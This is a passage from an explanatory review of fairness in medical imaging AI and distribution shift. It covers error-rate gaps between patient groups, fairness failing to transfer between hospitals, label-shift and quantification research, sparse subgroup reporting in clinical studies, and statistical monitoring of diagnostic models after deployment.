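| Per 1,000 patients | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Clear X-rays (10% ill) | 700 | 700 |
| Borderline X-rays (40% ill) | 100 | 250 |
| Abnormal X-rays (90% ill) | 200 | 50 |
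| Ill patients | 290 | 215 |
| Ill patients missed | 70 (24%) | 70 (33%) |
| Healthy patients flagged | 80 (11%) | 155 (20%) |

The model has higher error rates of both kinds in the second group because that group has more borderline cases. The model's probabilities are right for every type of X-ray, and doctors treat patients with the same risk alike. To bring the second group's miss rate down to 24%, doctors would have to follow up about 180 more of its patients with clear X-rays, of whom about 162 would be healthy.

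Pfohl and colleagues propose a way to tell such differences from others. They weight the whole population to match one group's features, classes or scores, then compare the weighted error rates with the group's own. In the example, weighting by type of X-ray would give everyone a miss rate of 33%, so the mix of X-rays fully explains the gap.

An explained gap can still be a problem, since the second group's X-rays might look borderline only because the model learned too little about that group. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their check can't always distinguish such poor fit from real differences between groups. They also assume accurate labels and representative data. If a patient's chance of entering the records depends on both illness and group, a model can be calibrated for each group in the recorded data but miscalibrated for the population it will serve.

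They applied the check outside medicine to US census data, with separate models predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 and has public health insurance. For insurance, adding race and ethnicity improved predictions in nearly every group, and the other features generally did not explain the gaps between groups. For income, adding race and ethnicity helped less, and the other features explained more of the gaps. An audit that compared only error rates would have missed this difference between the two tasks. These were experimental models, so the results don't show how any system in use treats people.

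### Transfer of fairness between hospitals

A gap in error rates between groups that is removed at one hospital may reappear at another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), two of whom had worked on the 2021 audit, tested this in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, covering four prediction tasks, four ways of grouping patients and six training methods, and tested them on five other datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

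On MIMIC-CXR itself, the miss rate for an enlarged heart after ordinary training differed by 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Group DRO and domain-adversarial training, which here removes information about the patient's group from the network's features, closed this gap with little loss in the area under the ROC curve. But for "no finding", models with more equal error rates had larger differences in calibration between groups, as one would expect from the fairness theorems, and lower average precision.

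Accuracy on MIMIC-CXR predicted accuracy on other data well, but fairness on MIMIC-CXR did not reliably predict fairness elsewhere. The correlation between models' gaps between groups on MIMIC-CXR and their gaps on the other data ranged from 0.98 for pleural effusion by age to −0.50 for collapsed lungs by sex and race. It was positive but weak in three of the 16 combinations of task and grouping. In five others it was negative, so models with smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR tended to have larger gaps on the other data.

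One model trained on CheXpert missed ill men and ill women about equally often on that dataset. On MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a different hospital, its miss rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women. An audit using only data from the original hospital would not have found this gap.

Yang and colleagues then compared ways to choose a model before moving it to another hospital. Across 42 combinations of dataset, task and grouping, models whose features contained the least information about the patient's group had smaller gaps in error rates between groups at the new hospital than models chosen for having the smallest gap at the original one. Domain-adversarial training gave the smallest gaps on average.

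The published p-values, some below 10⁻⁹⁰, overstate the support for this advice. The researchers calculated them by comparing 1,000 bootstrap averages for each rule, so drawing more resamples would make them smaller without adding any patients. The 42 combinations also reuse the same few collections. The mechanism is uncertain too. Glocker and colleagues could predict race about as well from the features of a network trained only on everyday photographs as from those of a disease model, so the presence of group information doesn't prove that a model uses it to diagnose disease.

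More recent work only partly tests these findings. Parikh and colleagues warn against making features look the same in every group when prevalence differs, which seems to contradict the advice to use domain-adversarial training. But they trained and tested their X-ray models on the same altered population, so their experiment doesn't show what happens at a new hospital. The method also narrowed the error-rate gaps in their tests. *FairGen* (2026), which adds synthetic medical images to balance the training data, reports trade-offs between fairness measures and no uniform improvement on three external datasets. That agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that fairness on one dataset is a poor guide to fairness on another.

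### When more data helps a group

Collecting more data from an under-represented group should help if its ill patients look different from those in other groups and the model has seen too few of them. It will do little about a gap in error rates caused by the shared threshold or a different mix of risks, and a model trained on more records with the same labelling errors would learn the same errors.

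Underrepresentation in the data can't explain all the gaps in the X-ray audit. Women accounted for 48% of the images in MIMIC-CXR, yet the model missed disease in women more often than in men. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also found that, among groups defined by more than one trait, the smallest did not always have the worst results.

Glocker and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training one model on CheXpert and another on MIMIC-CXR, then testing each on both datasets. Black patients made up 7% of the training scans in CheXpert and 18% in MIMIC-CXR. Both models missed 23% of ill Black patients on the CheXpert test set and 25% on the MIMIC-CXR test set. The larger share in training made no visible difference, which suggests that the gaps depended more on the test patients than on the training data. However, the training sets also differ in size, hospital and prevalence, and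 each model was tested on unfamiliar data in one of the two tests, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the group's share.

Other results are more favourable to adding data. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) reports that training first on synthetic X-rays reduced the gap in miss rates between the best and worst groups by 19% on average, so a gap of 10 points would shrink to about 8. The average area under the curve also rose by 6.5%. The benefit seems to have come from better features, since performance improved for every patient group. In SubpopBench, better features also helped when some kinds of case were rare, although the gains were small.

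In the census experiments, a shared income model was poorly calibrated for people in the "Other" racial category. Adding race as an input did not solve the problem, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the shared model may have fitted the "Other" group badly because that group was under-represented. If so, separate training helped by letting a model learn the group's own pattern from existing data.

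Where a group's data come from can matter as much as the group's share of the training data. *The Case for Local AI Development* discusses software that detects tuberculosis and silicosis, a lung disease caused by dust, in former miners in southern Africa. It argues for developing such systems locally, because imported ones become less accurate when patients, diseases and imaging methods differ from those in the training data. Adding more X-rays of Black patients from Boston would not necessarily help a model detect silicosis in these miners.

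### Thresholds, labels and benefit

If a gap in error rates between groups comes from the shared threshold, adjusting the threshold or correcting for prevalence in each group can address it without retraining. Bernhardt and colleagues recommend such methods when the link between image and disease is the same in every group. Correcting for prevalence can still leave a higher miss rate in a group where disease is rare.

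Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object to separate thresholds on practical grounds. Thresholds estimated from small groups are unreliable, and combining attributes multiplies the number of thresholds needed. Two sexes, five age bands, six racial categories and three types of insurance would require 180. People also describe their own race inconsistently. And if one group's ROC curve lies entirely below another's, no pair of thresholds makes both error rates equal across the groups, so equalizing them would require the developer to deliberately worsen decisions for the better-served group.

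Setting a separate threshold for each disease avoids some of these problems. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) gave rare diseases and small groups more weight in training, then chose thresholds with rare diseases in mind. On the VinDr-CXR collection, the share of rare-disease cases the model missed fell from 67% to 27%, and miss rates for the worst-served age and sex groups also fell sharply. On MIMIC-CXR, a similar change reduced the share missed only from 87% to 74%. Lower thresholds usually find more ill patients but also raise more false alarms, so miss rates alone don't show whether patients would be better off.

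None of these adjustments corrects wrong labels. Bernhardt and colleagues consider relabelling the images the most effective remedy, and possibly the only one, when doctors underdiagnose a group. But radiologists can relabel only existing X-rays. People with low incomes may see doctors less often, and patients who were never sent for an X-ray appear in neither the training data nor the audit. These patients need better access to care before an improved model can help them.

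The remaining proposal is to judge a model by how much it helps each group, without requiring equal error rates. Pfohl and colleagues use net benefit, which counts the ill patients a model finds and subtracts its false alarms, weighted by their harm relative to a miss. In the example with three types of X-ray, a threshold of 30% implies that a false alarm is 3/7 as bad as a miss. For each 1,000 patients in the second group, the model finds 145 ill patients and gives 155 false alarms, so its net benefit is 145 − 155 × 3/7, or about 79. With equal miss rates, the model would find 18 more ill patients but give 162 more false alarms, and the group's net benefit would fall to about 27.

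By this measure, the second group is better off with the unequal miss rate. This conclusion depends on accurate labels and on the 3/7 weight, which someone has to choose. Patients who fear a missed cancer may weigh the errors differently. In the example where doctors diagnosed only half of the ill patients in one group, the model that copies the doctors would have the higher net benefit, because every extra patient the accurate model finds is recorded as healthy and counted as a false alarm.

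## What reviews and reporting practice treat as settled

Audits like these are still disputed, even though technical papers often describe label shift as well studied. Most of that work is about estimating a new class mix when the label shift assumption holds, but in an audit nobody knows whether it holds for the patients. Surveys of the field, and reviews that count what clinical studies report, show that researchers judge progress on these two problems differently.

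### How label shift came to be called well studied

In 2018, Lipton and colleagues called covariate shift well studied and label shift under-explored. They suggested that researchers may find it more natural to compare input frequencies, because they have samples of inputs from both training and deployment. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (2019) still described label shift as little studied, though computationally easier to handle than covariate shift.

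*Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (2021) said the problem had received much attention. *Online Label Shift* (2023) called the case of a fixed new class mix extensively studied. The same year, Garg and colleagues wrote in *RLSbench* that principled methods with strong theoretical guarantees existed for both label shift and covariate shift. Lipton and Smola co-authored both the 2018 paper and *RLSbench*, so the change doesn't just reflect different groups with different standards.

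But *RLSbench* says that real data usually violate the assumptions behind these guarantees to some degree. It calls the methods' sensitivity to changes within the classes "precariously under explored".

Most of these statements come from papers that propose a new method, and their authors have a reason to call their topic neglected. Even so, the gaps they describe have become narrower. In 2018 and 2019, the gap was how to estimate the class mix itself. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) says researchers have studied both kinds of shift extensively, and looks for estimates that make the best statistical use of the data. In 2026, Li and colleagues knew of only one earlier attempt to measure the uncertainty of importance weights in finite samples.

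### Estimating the class mix for its own sake

Sometimes a user wants to estimate only the class mix, such as the share of product reviews that are positive. This task is called quantification. *Learning to Quantify* (Esuli, Fabris and colleagues, 2023) treats it as known that simply counting a classifier's predictions often gives a biased estimate, as when the test flags 26% of patients at a clinic with 20% prevalence.

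Researchers in quantification have described their field as new for years. In *A Review on Quantification Learning*, González, Castaño and colleagues (2016) called it relatively new. Bunse, González and colleagues (2024) hoped that their workshop proceedings would make it better known to potential users, and Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich (2025) still called it relatively young.

*A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods*, by Schumacher and colleagues, tested 24 methods on more than 40 datasets because nobody had yet published a comprehensive comparison to help users choose a method. No single method did best overall. A proof that an estimator converges to the true class mix is therefore not enough to choose an estimator for a limited sample.

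Most earlier tests of quantification methods covered only label shift, but *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) also simulated several other kinds of shift. Many methods that were robust to label shift were not robust to the others, and none seemed able to handle every kind. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) explains that quantification under covariate shift often requires further assumptions or domain knowledge. For example, a post probably expresses the same sentiment on two social media platforms, but the platforms may attract different posts, so a method that assumes label shift would be the wrong choice.

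### Surveys of generalisation to new populations

Surveys of out-of-distribution generalisation (performing well on populations that differ from the training population) give less consistent accounts of progress. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Domain Generalization* that ten years of research had made great progress and produced a broad range of methods. In the same month, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) called the problem unsolvable without assumptions about the task. The two statements are compatible, but a growing number of methods is weak evidence of better performance. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found that such methods did almost no better than well-tuned ordinary training.

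Later reviews are more cautious. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers have paid much less attention to evaluation than to new algorithms. It calls for evaluations that measure overall performance and identify where a model works well and where it doesn't. *Contextures* (2025) concludes that out-of-distribution generalisation is extremely hard in theory and practice, even though its analysis assumes covariate shift, which Lipton and colleagues had called well studied seven years earlier.

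Some surveys barely separate a change in class mix from other shifts. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) divides the subject into covariate shift and semantic shift, which it defines as a change in p(y|x) and associates mainly with new classes. A rise in pneumonia would fit this definition, because it changes the probability of pneumonia for a given X-ray. But the methods listed for semantic shift include anomaly detection and the recognition of unknown classes. These detect unfamiliar cases, so they would not detect the rise if January's pneumonia patients look the same as August's.

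Tamang and colleagues acknowledge that their two categories are too simple for many applications, because shifts often occur together. They also say that researchers have not yet established the best way to detect shifts in complex real-world data.

*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) goes further in combining the problems. It surveys models for data with a network structure, such as molecules, and finds distribution shift in nearly every application. It lists changes in graph size, structure, features and the balance of labels, and calls them "one challenge wearing many costumes". Grouping them may help researchers in different fields find each other's work, but the same remedy won't suit every change. One common response it describes is to align the training and deployment data, but Zhao and colleagues proved that this forces errors when the class mixes differ.

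### What clinical studies report

Systematic reviews count what researchers and manufacturers publish. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, examined 545 studies of 252 radiology products. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) up to 2023, and *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers those from 2024. Other reviews each cover one area of medicine: *Use of AI in Identification of Sexually Transmitted Infections and Anogenital Dermatoses*, *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* and *Smart Devices and Multimodal Systems for Mental Health Monitoring*.

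| Area | Sample | What the reviewers looked for | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial radiology products | 545 studies | Number of patients by sex, age or race | 72% |
| Commercial radiology products | 545 studies | Number of patients and performance by group | 14% |
| FDA-cleared devices, 1995–2023 | 691 devices | Any assessment of bias | 8.7% |
| FDA-authorised devices, 2024 | 168 devices | Race or ethnicity of patients | 15.5% |
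| Sexual infections and genital skin conditions | 140 studies | Test on external or newly collected images | 5.7% |
| Sexual infections and genital skin conditions | 140 studies | Performance by race or ethnicity | 1.4% |
| Palliative care | 121 studies | Performance by group, or steps to reduce bias | 6.6% |
| Mental health monitoring | 44 studies | Test on independent data | 7% |

These percentages depend on what the reviewers counted. According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting*, 4.5% of devices had demographic information. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* describes another review, of 692 devices from the same period, in which about 22% had it. The two lists of devices must overlap heavily, so most of the difference probably comes from how each review defined demographic information. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* classifies all 31 of its devices with demographic information by their share of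 participants from racial or ethnic minorities, so it may have counted only devices that reported this share. Its 4.5% is close to the 3.6% of devices in the other review that reported race or ethnicity.

Missing results also don't prove that nobody did the analysis. Walston and colleagues point out that manufacturers don't have to publish the evidence they submit for approval. But a hospital that wants to know how a product performs on its own patients can only use what is public.

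Studies have not clearly become more likely to report results by group over time. Walston and colleagues found that the odds of a study doing so rose by about 4% a year, but the confidence interval ran from a 4% fall to a 13% rise. The odds of reporting patient numbers by group rose more clearly, by 6.5% a year. Manufacturer funding made no detectable difference to whether studies reported results by group.

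A classifier's overall result is compatible with a wide range of results for each group. Walston and colleagues take an overall sensitivity of 84% and assume that women make up 47% of patients. If women also make up 47% of the ill patients, and all the missed cases are women, sensitivity for women is only 66%. If a group makes up 14% of ill patients, a classifier could miss every ill person in it and still have an overall sensitivity of 86%.

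Reporting more results by group is not enough if the groups are too small. Walston and colleagues estimate that measuring a sensitivity near 90% to within five percentage points requires at least 139 ill patients of each sex. For tuberculosis at 10% prevalence, that means about 1,400 men and 1,400 women, but one study with this prevalence had only 1,232 patients altogether. At 1% prevalence, the same precision would require nearly 14,000 patients of each sex. By this method, 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets may be too small to compare men and women.

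Walston and colleagues chose tuberculosis because studies of it most often reported the prevalence needed for the calculation, which suggests that studies of other diseases often omit prevalence. Prevalence was 0.2% in one tuberculosis dataset and 59.5% in another. A test with 90% sensitivity and specificity would have a precision below 2% in the first and about 93% in the second, so a published precision is hard to interpret without the prevalence.

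*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* considers testing on outside data an invaluable step, but warns that similar performance on different sets of stored records doesn't show that a model is useful in practice.

### Monitoring after deployment

A test before release can't cover every later change, so some researchers want hospitals to keep checking models in use. In a 2025 position paper, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues call for formal statistical tests with known error rates. They cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They say current checks are manual and sporadic and rely too much on averages, which can hide a decline in model performance for one group of patients.

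The proposal starts by testing whether the data have changed. For a single measurement such as a risk score, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the distributions before and after deployment. The Anderson–Darling test is better at detecting changes in rare values. For images and other complex data, the proposal lists maximum mean discrepancy, which compares whole samples across many features at once.

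If the data have changed, the next step is to test whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount τ:

H₀: performance before − performance after ≤ τ

H₁: performance before − performance after > τ

If the hospital measures performance by precision, a fall in prevalence alone can raise an alarm.

A further test compares patients' characteristics together with whether each prediction was right, which can reveal a decline in performance for one group even when the average stays the same. The hospital would then collect labels from the affected group and recalibrate the model. The proposal covers diagnostic and risk models but not language models or other generative systems.

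### Why scarce labels are the main obstacle

Unlabelled cases are enough to test whether the inputs have changed, but testing performance requires the true classes. In medicine, these are confirmed diagnoses, which are often late, expensive or unavailable.

Suppose a model's sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80%. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs roughly 70 confirmed ill patients for a four in five chance of detecting the fall. If a clinic chooses patients at random, it must confirm about 350 diagnoses at 20% prevalence and 7,000 at 1%. A clinic that sees 100 patients a day would have to check every patient for ten weeks to reach 7,000. Separate tests for men and women would double these numbers.

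Dolin and colleagues suggest substitutes for missing labels, such as billing codes, laboratory results or earlier outcomes. A hospital might use readmission within 30 days instead of readmission within 90 days. They acknowledge that substitutes can be noisy and become less reliable over time. They also suggest labelling the most informative patients, such as those the model is least certain about. A clinic would still need to check some patients whom the model confidently classifies as healthy, because this method could miss those who are ill.

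The performance test can also miss a real decline when labels are scarce, because its starting assumption is that nothing important has changed. With ten confirmed ill patients, it would detect the fall from 90% to 80% only about one time in eight, so a hospital could go months without an alarm because it had too few labels. Dolin and colleagues present the test as useful for demonstrating that performance has held up, but to demonstrate that, the hospital would have to reverse the hypotheses and require evidence that any decline is smaller than τ.

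Testing many groups and measures also produces more false alarms. Dolin and colleagues recommend methods that control them, but stricter tests generally need more data to detect a real decline.

### Alternatives to formal testing

One alternative is continual learning, in which a model updates itself as new data arrive. It can respond to a change without waiting for a test to confirm it. Dolin and colleagues object that it usually needs even more frequent labels, and that a constantly changing model is hard for regulators to audit. Without an outside check, the updates can also follow random fluctuations and make the model worse.

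Some other methods calculate the probability that a change has occurred, while others track whether prediction sets grow larger. Dolin and colleagues argue that the first approach depends on prior assumptions that are hard to justify in medicine, and that the second often gives a warning only after performance has fallen. They favour hypothesis tests themselves, and they don't compare the methods on the same hospital data.

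Hospitals can also rely on clinicians to notice problems. Many false alarms, like those from the sepsis model in Michigan, are hard to overlook. Missed cases are less visible because the model gives no alert, and Dolin and colleagues warn that patients may already have been harmed by the time clinicians notice a decline in the model's performance.

Existing regulation addresses part of the problem. FDA guidance emphasises monitoring a model's performance in real use. Manufacturers can also submit a predetermined change control plan, which sets out how they will modify a device after approval. Only 28 of the 168 devices in the 2024 review (16.7%) had one. Such a plan can make it easier to update a model after a shift, but someone still has to notice that the model needs updating.
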